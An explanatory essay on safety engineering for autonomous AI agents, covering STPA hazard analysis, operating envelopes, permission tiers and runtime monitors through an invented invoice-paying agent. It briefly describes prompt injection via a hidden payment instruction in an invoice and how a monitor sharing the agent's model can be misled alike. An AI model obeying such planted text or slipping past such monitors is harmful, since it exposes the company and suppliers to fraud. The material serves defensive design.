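# Operating envelopes and required monitoring for autonomous AI agents with correlated errors and open-ended inputs

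## What it means for an AI agent to act without confirmation

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more, chooses and carries out actions through software tools over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. In many cases a person still approves each action before the agent takes it. Companies that want to drop that approval need two safeguards to provide much of the protection it gave: an operating envelope, which limits what the agent may do, and monitoring, which tracks what the agent does so that it can be stopped. Older kinds of automation rely on similar safeguards. They are harder to make effective for agents because agents' errors tend to occur together and because nobody can list in advance everything agents will have to read.

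A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as requests and executes them. A tool call is a request to a program that reads or changes something outside the agent. The result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks might describe and test their agents, distinguishes agents from chatbots on the grounds that a tool call can change the world directly, while a chatbot's answer changes nothing until a person acts on it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's plans alter the world it then observes, so an early mistake can become the basis for later steps.

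The example throughout is an invented company that uses an agent to handle the 800 or so supplier invoices it receives by email each day. For each invoice, the agent reads the email and its attachment, looks up the matching order in the purchasing system, and compares the quantities and the price. If the supplier has given a new bank account, the agent updates the supplier's record. Finally, it releases the payment. The lookup, the update and the release are each a tool call.

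### From a proposed payment to a payment

Human confirmation means that a person approves a specific action before the agent carries it out. At the invoice company, a clerk would see the supplier, the amount and the account on a screen and click to approve. If the agent has misread €1,200 as €12,000, the clerk has a chance to reject the payment, whereas an agent acting without confirmation would pay the wrong amount.

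Acting without confirmation matters more when the action can't be undone. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by reversibility. They count updating internal records as reversible and moving funds as irreversible. The invoice agent does both, and the combination is worse than the separate classes suggest. A clerk can restore the old bank account details in a few seconds, but that doesn't help once a payment has gone to the new account.

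Removing the confirmation step also removes some incidental protection. A clerk who approves payments all morning may notice that five suppliers have changed banks since Monday, even though each change looked fine by itself. Without the clerk, the agent repeats a mistake at its own speed until another check catches it. People still exercise judgement, but earlier, when they decide which payments the agent may make and what should happen when the agent makes a mistake.

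Hsu and colleagues define five autonomy tiers, partly by who or what takes over when the agent cannot continue. In the middle tier, a person approves every material action. One tier up, the agent handles the whole task within its limits and asks for help when it is uncertain. In the top tier, nobody approves actions as they happen. Software blocks actions outside the limits, and the system brings itself to a tested safe state and tells a person afterwards. An invoice agent that pays without confirmation and has such a safe state belongs in the top tier. An agent's tier depends on behaviour, not on settings alone. If the logs show clerks accepting every proposal by reflex, Hsu and colleagues place the agent one tier higher than its approval button would suggest. By that standard, some agents already act without confirmation in practice, although their owners believe otherwise.

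Software acted without confirmation before AI agents did. Hsu and colleagues' example of the top tier is a system that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, under pre-set rules, to stop fraud. An agent that reads free-form email and chooses its own steps is a harder case, since its owner has a much less exact description of what it will do. Skipping confirmation is still attractive because 800 approvals a day, at one minute each, take more than thirteen hours of a person's time.

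### How much agents already do on their own

Coding agents show the change most clearly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running a command or modifying a file (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person. On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

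Before the change, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. Releasing supplier payments seems closer to that category than to editing a file on a laptop.

The most detailed recent figures on how long agents can work alone come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report of 18 November 2026 on agents inside the company's research organisation. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing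 the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports the company's caution that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Success rates also don't measure how much the failures cost, which matters most for payments.

Total running time has also grown quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Not all of that time counts as unsupervised work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an October 2026 article on Anthropic's study of its own staff, reports that agents there spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This waiting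 time is a large part of what a company hopes to save when it stops requiring confirmation.

Other businesses look less settled. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% said they already let some changes to live systems through on automated tests alone, or were building towards that within a year. The July figure was 75%. The nineteen-point drop may partly reflect who happened to answer, but it doesn't support the idea that companies are all moving steadily towards less confirmation.

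### Hazards, limits and ways to stop

Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice company in a supplier's name to announce a new bank account. The agent treats the email as genuine and changes the record. The changed record is a *hazard*, a system state that leads to a loss in bad enough circumstances. No money has left the company yet. If a clerk corrects the record before the supplier's next invoice arrives, the company loses nothing, but if a large invoice comes first, it loses the whole payment.

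The *operating envelope* is the stated set of conditions, permitted actions and limits within which the agent may act without human confirmation. The invoice agent's envelope might let it pay invoices that match an order from a known supplier, up to a certain amount, with a lower limit for any account that has just changed. The part of the envelope that describes the conditions of use (task, data, place, users and time) is called the *operational design domain*, or ODD, a term borrowed from automated driving. Usage of these terms varies. Hsu and colleagues use "operating boundary", which also includes the controls around the agent. Bensalem and colleagues use "autonomy envelope" for the level of autonomy, the permitted tools and the time until the next checkpoint, and treat the ODD separately.

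A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks whether the agent is inside its envelope while it works. Here it could be a separate program that compares each payment request with the order, the supplier's past invoices and the date the bank account last changed. When the monitor raises an alarm, or the agent leaves its envelope, the system moves to its *fallback*, a safe state chosen in advance. The payment system might hold every payment it has not yet released while clerks take over the queue. The delay causes problems for suppliers, but the company can make good a late payment far more easily than a stolen one.

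*Stop time* is the time from the first wrong action until something prevents further wrong actions, including the period before anyone or anything notices a problem. If the 800 invoices arrive evenly over an eight-hour day and a fault sends every payment to the wrong account, a stop time of thirty minutes results in fifty wrong payments, and a stop time of two minutes results in three or four.

*Correlated errors* occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and its monitor misjudges one in 100. If the errors are independent, the monitor will miss a bad payment about once in 100,000 payments, or once every 125 working days at a company that makes 800 payments a day. If the monitor runs on the same language model and is misled by the same invoices, it could miss nearly every bad payment, which is almost one a day. These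 error rates are made up, but the roughly hundredfold difference between the two results comes only from the assumption about independence.

*Open-ended inputs* are inputs whose possible kinds nobody can fully list or sample before use. Anyone with the company's address can send the agent an invoice in a format it has not handled before, a reminder that looks like a second invoice, or a document with a hidden line telling it to pay at once. A *prompt injection* occurs if the agent wrongly treats such a line as an instruction. Bensalem and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical uses demand, because no designer can list all the ways such an agent may fail.

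### The argument for unconfirmed action

Put in these terms, the case for letting the invoice agent pay without asking rests on five premises:

1. The company has found the hazards that matter.
2. The limits, if the agent keeps to them, keep losses tolerable.
3. Something the agent cannot override enforces the limits and stops the agent in time.
4. The agent, its monitor and other agents do not fail together often enough to void the loss estimate.
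5. The evidence covers the conditions met in use, or the system recognises those conditions as outside it.

If all five conditions hold, the agent may act without confirmation within its envelope. If one fails, the company no longer has its reason for removing the clerk, though the agent isn't necessarily dangerous. Hsu and colleagues propose a claim similar in form, that an agent functions reliably within its operating boundary, and specify what would refute it. For example, the claim fails if the agent continues after leaving its domain, or if a documented control is missing from the running system.

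The second premise requires somebody to decide what "tolerable" means, which no measurement can settle. The company's owners may accept one misdirected payment a year, while the small supplier who goes unpaid that month may disagree.

The most important words in the third premise are "cannot override". A payment system that refuses payments above a certain amount satisfies the premise, but an instruction telling the agent not to make them does not, because the component that might fail would be the one enforcing the rule. Hsu and colleagues draw this distinction for platforms on which a company builds many agents, where they want forbidden actions to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can be enough, because the facts needed to judge an action become available at different stages. Their example is a care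 robot, but the same applies to invoices. A check on the agent's plan can establish that it intends to pay the right supplier, but only a later check against outside records can establish who owns the account.

The fourth premise includes "other agents" because a company seldom runs just one. Hsu and colleagues warn that when many agents share a platform, a compromised tool or an over-broad set of access rights affects all of them at once, and that assessing each agent separately will not reveal this. A company could estimate the losses from one invoice agent quite accurately and still know little about what it would lose if agents across the finance department failed on the same day.

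The fifth premise can hold in two ways. Either new inputs resemble those the system was tested on, or the system recognizes that a case is unfamiliar and uses its fallback. Tests on last year's invoices, for example, are evidence only about similar invoices. The system has to recognize other inputs as unfamiliar, including kinds that nobody thought to test. This is probably the hardest premise to establish, and the others depend on it, because an error rate measured under one set of conditions may be a poor guide to the rate under another.

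A company can check the second and third premises fairly directly, by calculating the worst loss the limits allow and by trying to make the agent break those limits. But both checks start from the company's list of hazards. If nobody has considered that the agent might email one supplier's bank details to another, the company will have no limit or monitor for that, and its loss estimate will leave it out.

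## Finding the hazards before setting the limits

The first premise in the case for letting the invoice agent pay without asking is that the company has found the hazards that matter. Engineers have two well-known ways to look for them. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system and works towards the harm their failures could cause. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works in the other direction, from the harm back to the commands that could cause it.

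### When every part works and the system still fails

In an FMEA, analysts list the components and record how each one can fail, why, and how the failure would affect the rest of the system. In a common version, they also score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores, for a maximum of 125, and address the highest-scoring failures first. One useful row for the invoice company might cover an outage of the purchasing system, which would stop the agent from finding the matching orders and delay payments to suppliers. The fix is fairly obvious, since the agent can retry and then tell a clerk.

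The row for the language model is much harder to write because the model, unlike a valve that sticks open or shut, can produce any text. Its failure mode is something like "wrong output", and the effects include everything the agent can do. The probability score is also doubtful. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in the *STPA Handbook*, the standard guide to the newer method, that failure probabilities presuppose random failures, and that software and people don't fail at random in this sense. They add that analysts can study components separately and combine the results only if the components behave the same alone as together and there are no feedback loops. An agent that uses each tool's result to choose its next step fails the second condition.

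Some accidents involve no broken component. The Mars Polar Lander's software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected landing. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software's requirements left it out, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In introductory slides on STPA, Thomas (2024) describes a failure of this kind, in which the computer disables the thruster in the air because its internal model wrongly places the spacecraft on the ground. Leveson and Thomas also describe rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. This disabled cars parked on Washington state's moving ferries, and the ferries were held up until enough tow trucks arrived.

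The forged email about a new bank account has the same structure. The agent reads the message accurately, the supplier database accepts the update, and the payment system pays the account on file. Every part meets its specification, but the money is still lost. An analyst could add "accepts a forged email" to the FMEA as a failure mode, but would have to think of the fraud first, without help from the list of parts.

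It is less clear how much better STPA does in practice. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at lower cost. In some comparisons, the evaluators withheld a real accident from the analysts, and only STPA found its cause. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, so this verdict is not neutral. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favors STPA over functional hazard analysis for software-intensive systems. But Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, got similar results from the two methods on a car's forward collision avoidance system.

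Google's experience is closer to the invoice company's, since its services are software with people around them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, by Google's own estimate, would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if discovered early. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) reports that the company's reliability engineers have since adopted STPA and the accident theory behind it. None of these comparisons involved a language-model agent, so the preference for STPA here rests mostly on the argument about interactions.

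### The invoice agent worked through

The analysis begins with losses, which Leveson and Thomas derive by asking what each stakeholder values. The company wants to keep its money, and suppliers want to be paid on time and to have their bank details kept private. This gives three losses: the company pays money it doesn't owe or pays the wrong party, a supplier is paid late, or a supplier's confidential details reach an outsider. A finance department working alone might well have listed only the first.

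Hazards come next, as states of the whole system:

- H1: A supplier's record contains a bank account that the supplier does not own.
- H2: A payment is about to go out that the company does not owe.
- H3: A valid invoice is near its due date and no payment is scheduled.
- H4: An outgoing message contains another supplier's details.

"The agent misreads an invoice" doesn't belong on the list of hazards because it is one possible cause of H2. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes analysts overlook less obvious ones, and they suggest listing at most seven to ten hazards. Negating each hazard gives a constraint on the system. For H1, the constraint is that every account on file must belong to the supplier named beside it.

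The analysts then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. At the invoice company, the finance manager sets the agent's limits, clerks can correct records or stop the agent, and the agent sends commands to the supplier database and the payment system. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the diagram can expose a controller that lacks the information it needs to choose safely. The invoice agent is such a controller, because it can change a supplier's bank account but its only information about who owns the new account comes from the email requesting the change. The diagram might also show that the mailbox connection the agent uses to read invoices lets it send messages too, which nobody intended and which could lead to H4.

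Every controller in the diagram also has a *process model*, its beliefs about the thing it controls. Engineers can read an aircraft brake computer's beliefs off its design, but they can't reliably do this for a language model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems, lists this opacity among the special difficulties, along with uncertainty about the system's capabilities. The invoice company's analysts can still list beliefs that would be dangerous ("the supplier has confirmed this account"), but they can't inspect the agent to see when it holds them.

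The most productive step is to search for *unsafe control actions*, commands that lead to a hazard in some context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to two of the agent's commands and to a temporary hold on payments to a supplier, which the agent would need in a sensible design.

| | Change bank details | Release a payment | Hold a supplier's payments |
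|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The supplier has moved banks and the old account stays on file | A valid invoice is due and no payment goes out | A new account is unconfirmed and payments continue |
| Given wrongly | The new account belongs to someone else | The invoice repeats one the company has already paid | The supplier's details are in order and its invoices are due |
| Wrong time or order | The change takes effect while a payment is in progress | The payment follows a change of account but precedes any check of it | The hold starts after the money has left |
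| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single command | Does not apply to a single command | The hold ends before anyone confirms the account, or continues long afterwards |

Each entry describes the actual conditions and leaves out what the agent believes. For example, an entry might read "The agent pays a changed account that nobody has checked." The agent's mistaken belief that the account is genuine is a cause, so it belongs in the last step, where analysts write *loss scenarios* to explain how the unsafe command could come about. For a payment to an unchecked account, the email may be forged, or a thief may have sent it from the supplier's real mailbox. The agent may also find a "confirmation" further down the same email thread and accept it. Leveson and Thomas also want scenarios in which the controller acts correctly and the command still fails, for example if the agent places a hold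 after the payment system has already loaded that day's payments.

The constraint covering all of these is that no payment may follow a change of bank details without an independent check. A check is independent if whoever sent the request could not also have supplied the confirmation. Calling the phone number that was on file before the change would qualify, but calling the number in the email or having a second agent read the same email would not. The constraint does not specify a phone call because Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution at this stage. They also recommend constraints for when prevention has failed. Here, if a payment reaches an unconfirmed account, the company must notice and try to recall it within a stated time.

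This constraint works against H3, since each hold delays payment to a genuine supplier. The extra work is probably manageable. If eight of the day's 800 invoices come from suppliers that have just changed banks, and each check takes five minutes, clerks spend forty minutes a day on checks, compared with more than thirteen hours if they had to approve every invoice.

### From requirements to rules that software can check

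Someone still has to judge whether a given payment violates a constraint written in plain English. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn the results of an adapted STPA into rules that software can apply. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in the email telling colleagues the new time. This happens without an attacker and with each tool working properly.

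Doshi and colleagues start from what the user and the other attendees of an event value, turn those values into losses, and derive two requirements. Notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees about any change. Software can't verify either requirement without definitions of "private" and "promptly", so they translate both into rules it can check. The privacy requirement becomes a data-flow rule. An event's details must be hidden from anyone not attending it, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that must be hidden from its recipient. The notification requirement becomes an ordering rule, under which one email to every attendee must directly follow each change.

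Translating a requirement into a rule can lose part of its meaning. If the user types the reason for the change into the description of the work meeting, the data-flow rule allows colleagues who attend that meeting to see it, although the original requirement forbids sending it. Analysts therefore have to check that the rules match the requirements, as well as that the agent follows the rules.

The rules have four tiers. Software separate from the agent would apply them to each tool call before the call runs. The right-hand column adapts them to the invoice agent.

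| Tier | Calendar agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private details may not flow into an email | No payment may go to a changed account without an independent check |
| Require | An email to each attendee must follow every change | A notice to the supplier's existing contact must follow every change of bank details |
| Allow | The first notice to each attendee needs no approval | A payment within the limit that matches its order needs no approval |
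| Confirm | The user must approve private details in an email | A clerk must approve a payment that differs from its order |

The tiers can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. That would prevent the leak, but it also seems to block the required notices whenever the agent must read the calendar to find the clash. Their less restrictive alternatives include hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes and asking for confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company.

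To apply a data-flow rule, software has to know which data are private. Doshi and colleagues would have the tools supply this information. They propose an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, under which every tool must declare what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A tool could also answer "unsure", which would trigger a confirmation. (Data-flow rules of this kind are better known as a defence against hostile text.)

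They tested the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser searches all sequences of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences that put private data in an outside email. With the policies and confirmation steps, the analyser found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

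This result shows that the design's rules prevent the leak without making the agent useless, at least for the modelled tools and for sequences within the length limit. It also depends on correct labels, so a clinic appointment labelled "public" would pass through. The result concerns a model of the system, because Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept a live agent's calls. Nor had they measured how often users would face a confirmation request. They confine the approach to agents with a narrow task because, they argue, nobody can state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. The invoice agent fits that restriction, but an office assistant with access to everything would not.

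### Handing the analysis to a language model

STPA produces long lists. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions (four types for each control action) and 320 loss scenarios (four for each unsafe control action). Writing these lists is tedious, so using a language model is attractive.

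Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite three early evaluations with poor results. One judged fewer than half of a model's outputs correct, another judged about half correct, and a third found the results unreliable without human intervention. Their own tool gives the model the full control diagram and leaves an engineer to discard the bad entries. They report high accuracy on a case from the STPA handbook, but that case has been public since 2018, so the model may have seen the answers in training. All these studies used models that are now old.

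Accuracy is also the wrong measure for the first premise, because the share of valid entries in a model's list doesn't show how many hazards the list leaves out. An engineer can strike out a silly entry in seconds, but nothing on the list prompts them to look for a missing one.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this by having a program do the enumeration instead of the model. The program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or justify leaving it blank. This guarantees that the model doesn't skip any type for a listed action. However, the model still writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely, and an action missing from the control structure gets no slots.

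Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the tool itself and counted how many of the 29 safety principles they had already derived with STPA appeared in the output. A pair of frontier models recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15, so a company that saves money on the model may get a much thinner analysis. But the models' instructions encoded these principles, so the test measures how well models recover known principles more than how well they find new ones. The scoring relied on matching words, and a language model acting as judge agreed with it only modestly (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when the researchers repeated the run under deterministic settings.

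On this evidence, a language model is useful for adding hazards to a list that people have started, but unreliable for deciding when the list is complete. This is particularly so if the same model runs the invoice agent, because it is likely to miss the same hazards in both roles.

### Whether the list is ever complete

Mylius found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasting as ways to identify hazards, but describe no systematic method. He argues that without one, nobody can be highly confident that no significant risk has been missed. That seems right, but a systematic method alone doesn't justify that confidence. Mylius doesn't claim that STPA does, and he accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

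Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". The claim covers only the ways a listed command can go wrong, not the list of commands, the contexts in which analysts consider them, or the losses the analysts started with. If analysts leave out a loss at the start, no later step is certain to add it. Tests against past accidents, like those Leveson and Thomas describe, can show that a method finds hazards that have already hurt someone, but not how many hazards have yet to hurt anyone.

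Defenders of STPA can reply that the company doesn't need a complete list of causes. Analysts state a hazard without reference to its cause, so the resulting constraint also applies to causes nobody imagined. The rule about changed accounts stops a payment whether the change came from a forged email, a dishonest clerk, a database fault or a trick not yet invented. This is a large advantage over a list of known frauds, which protects only against the frauds on it.

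The reply covers unforeseen causes, but only of hazards already on the list. The wording of the constraint also matters. Suppose a fraudster poses as a new supplier instead of an existing one. The company creates a new record with the fraudster's account, and the rule doesn't apply because no bank details have *changed*. "No payment to an account that nobody has independently confirmed" would close that gap, but someone had to think of the new supplier to see it. Finding hazards therefore still depends on imagination, though less than before.

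Mylius responds to the complaint that STPA is slow and laborious by suggesting that analysts concentrate on the losses they fear most. This is sensible advice for a small company, but it means deliberately accepting gaps elsewhere. The invoice company might analyse misdirected payments in depth and spend only an afternoon on leaked bank details.

Forbidding commands that haven't been analysed can reduce the harm from gaps in the hazard analysis. If the payment system, the database and the mailbox accept only the commands in the control structure, the agent can't carry out a command the analysts forgot. For instance, the agent would have no permission to send email until someone had worked through the four types of unsafe control action for outgoing messages. Analysts then have to find the hazards of a short list of permitted commands, rather than of everything a language model might attempt.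 The agent still uses those commands in open-ended contexts, so a permitted payment can still be the wrong one.

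## Defining the operating envelope

The previous step limited the invoice agent to commands that analysts have examined. The operating envelope also limits the size of each payment, the number of payments per hour, and the accounts that can receive them. The second premise in the case for unconfirmed action is that staying within these limits keeps losses tolerable.

### From aircraft to invoices

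The idea comes from aviation, where an aircraft's *flight envelope* is the set of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. These limits depend on each other. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees, the wings must produce lift equal to twice the aircraft's weight. This raises their stall speed by about 41%, so a speed that is safe in straight flight may be too slow in the turn. Engineers therefore draw the envelope as a region on a chart instead of listing separate maximums. The invoice agent also needs limits that depend on each other. A payment of €5,000 may be fine for a supplier whose account hasn't changed in years, but too large for one whose account changed this morning.

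On many aircraft, pilots stay inside the envelope by knowing the limits and watching the instruments, so a pilot's mistake can take the aircraft outside it. On the Airbus A320, flight computers normally prevent this by blocking commands that would stall or overload the aircraft.

SAE J3016, the engineering standard for levels of driving automation, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which an automated driving feature is designed to function. These can include weather, area, time of day and road type. ISO 34503, an international standard for specifying ODDs, groups the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as other traffic.

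Hsu and colleagues take the ODD from J3016 but argue that it is not enough for an agent. A car carries passengers between two points, whereas an agent can take many different kinds of action, so they describe the actions and the controls separately. They also treat the ODD as an open set. Their draft lists 52 possible uses in finance, each varying with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the cost of failure and the jurisdiction. They think a standard can fix the headings of an ODD but that institutions will have to write the contents one at a time.

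It is also harder to tell when an agent has left its ODD than when a car has. A car can measure rain with a sensor, but checking whether an email comes from a known supplier requires interpreting the email, and a forger will try to deceive whoever or whatever does the checking.

### Permission lists, filters and autonomy levels

A *permission list* names the actions an agent may take. The invoice agent's list might include reading email, looking up orders and releasing payments, and a payment to a fraudster would comply with it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a similar real case. A Vietnamese bank was trying out an agent that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The agent had permission to screen those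 customers, but the bank hadn't yet established that the agent could handle their names, which is a matter for the ODD.

Tuan and Sanyal define an envelope as having five parts: the permission list, the autonomy level, the subjects the agent may reason about, the properties that must hold throughout, and the regulations that apply.

A *content filter* checks text for harmful material, but an instruction to release €4,800 to a supplier contains none, whether or not the company owes the money. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark in which sixteen agents, built on models that are now old, scored 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote and 30.4% for the safety of what they did. The gap suggests that safe text is poor evidence of safe action, though it doesn't prove that filters can't help.

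An *autonomy level* describes how much an agent does before a person steps in, but not how much harm it can do. Judging only by the type of action, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

### Two formal definitions

Hsu and colleagues write the scope of their claim about an agent as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

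D is the *deployment*, meaning one particular installation of an agent. It includes the model and its version, the surrounding program, the tools, the access rights, the operating environment and the accountable owner. The same product with different access rights is a different deployment. The other symbols are:

- T is the autonomy tier. At T0 the agent only reads or suggests, and at T1 it helps with single actions that a person starts. The three higher tiers are the ones already described: approval of every material action (T2), requests for help when uncertain (T3) and no approval (T4). A deployment whose limits or fallback nobody has specified gets the status U, for "unprofiled".
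- O is the ODD, which covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure.
- A⁺ is the set of action classes the agent may use, and A⁻ is the set it may not use.
- C is the *control envelope*, the containment around the agent. It can include restricted access rights, payment caps, approval gates, logs and a tested off switch. (This is narrower than "operating envelope", which covers all five elements.)

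Listing the prohibited classes separately shows testers what to try to make the agent do and reveals any class that the company has put on neither list.

S(D) specifies only where the claim applies. The complete profile is P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}. E is the evidence and where it came from. F is a set of *floors*, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good average results can't offset. V specifies how long the claim lasts and which changes end it early, and I identifies the issuer, the deployment and the method.

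The relevant evidence depends on the tier. A T3 agent hands difficult cases to a person, so much of the risk is in the handoff. For a T4 agent, the main question is how much damage the safe state prevents. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable. Human backup can be unreliable because people easily start approving cases by reflex.

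Bensalem and colleagues use a shorter definition:

ℰ(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

Here ŵ is the system's current estimate of the state of the world, L is the autonomy level, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the *horizon*, the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. Their ODD is W_ODD, the subset of states for which the system is certified, out of all the states W that the agent could meet. The envelope determines how much freedom the agent has while the estimated state is inside W_ODD. If the estimate falls outside it, the system blocks the affected part of the plan or falls back.

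In their care robot example, one of the rooms the robot should visit is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. A corridor is badly lit but still inside the ODD, so the robot may use it at reduced speed. The invoice agent could work the same way. If the purchasing system starts returning incomplete orders, the agent might keep reading and drafting, but releasing payments would be removed from Π until the orders are reliable again. Bensalem and colleagues require such changes to favor less autonomy when conditions get worse.

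Their ODD keeps the driving version's physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day, and adds who has authority over what and which social norms apply. For an invoice agent, authority probably matters most, since the central question about a changed bank account is who had the right to change it.

The two definitions differ mainly in how they handle change over time. Hsu and colleagues write the envelope down, test it and let the claim lapse when something important changes. Bensalem and colleagues recalculate the envelope as the agent works, which adapts faster but makes the limits only as good as the estimate ŵ. If that estimate wrongly indicates ordinary conditions, the agent will get the freedom allowed in ordinary conditions. A company could use both, with a written envelope as the outer limit and a recalculated one that can only shrink within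 it.

Neither formula contains an amount of money. Hsu and colleagues put caps inside C, while Bensalem and colleagues derive them from the user's role and pass them to later checks. Until someone fills in those numbers, neither kind of envelope has any bearing on the second premise.

### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

Hsu and colleagues define twelve classes of action, ranging from reading to creating other agents. The table's right-hand column lists their assignments for the invoice agent.

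| Class | How hard to undo | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | No change to undo | Permitted for invoices, orders and supplier records |
| A2 Analyse or compute | No change to undo | Permitted |
| A3 Draft for a person | Fully reversible | Permitted |
| A4 Recommend or route | Fully reversible | Permitted, to pass unusual invoices to a clerk |
| A5 Write internal records | Reversible | Permitted, but new bank details need an independent check before use |
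| A6 Submit or commit internally | Partly reversible | Permitted, to mark an invoice as matched |
| A7 Communicate externally | Hard to reverse | Only a standard notice to a supplier's existing contact |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Partly reversible | Permitted, to hold a supplier's payments |
| A9 Move funds | Irreversible | Permitted within the limits below |
| A10 File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect | Prohibited |
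| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible, and adds risk | Prohibited |
| A12 Delegate or create agents | Multiplies what the agent can do | Prohibited |

The order also reflects consequences, so it isn't a strict ranking by reversibility. For example, a hold on payments (A8) comes after an email to an outsider (A7), even though the hold is easier to undo. The entry for reading doesn't account for leaks, which Hsu and colleagues leave out of their scope. The invoice company has to consider them because it counts the exposure of a supplier's bank details as a loss.

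Entry A9 needs the most justification. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank whose agent sorts out problem payments. That agent works at T2 and may read, analyse, draft and update records, but may not move funds. The invoice company wants to let its agent move funds with less supervision than the bank's agent has, so it has to rely more on its numerical limits.

### The invoice agent's limits and its worst loss

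The rest of the envelope might look like this:

- The agent works at T4, on euro invoices that arrive by email from suppliers on file and match an open order.
- The payment system refuses any payment above €5,000 unless a clerk approves it.
- It releases at most 40 of the agent's payments in an hour.
- It refuses payments to any account that nobody has independently confirmed.
- The fallback is a hold on all unreleased payments.

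At 40 payments an hour, paying a day's 800 invoices takes 20 hours, so payments continue into the night. Suppliers won't mind, because invoices are usually due in days or weeks.

Suppose the stop time is three hours. The most the company can pay out wrongly in that time is the cap multiplied by the rate and the stop time:

€5,000 × 40 per hour × 3 hours = €600,000

This is an upper limit. The company would lose this much only if all 120 payments were wrong and at the cap, and it recovered nothing. Most faults would realistically cost much less. But the premise concerns what the limits allow, and a fraudster who has found a way through has every reason to ask for the maximum each time.

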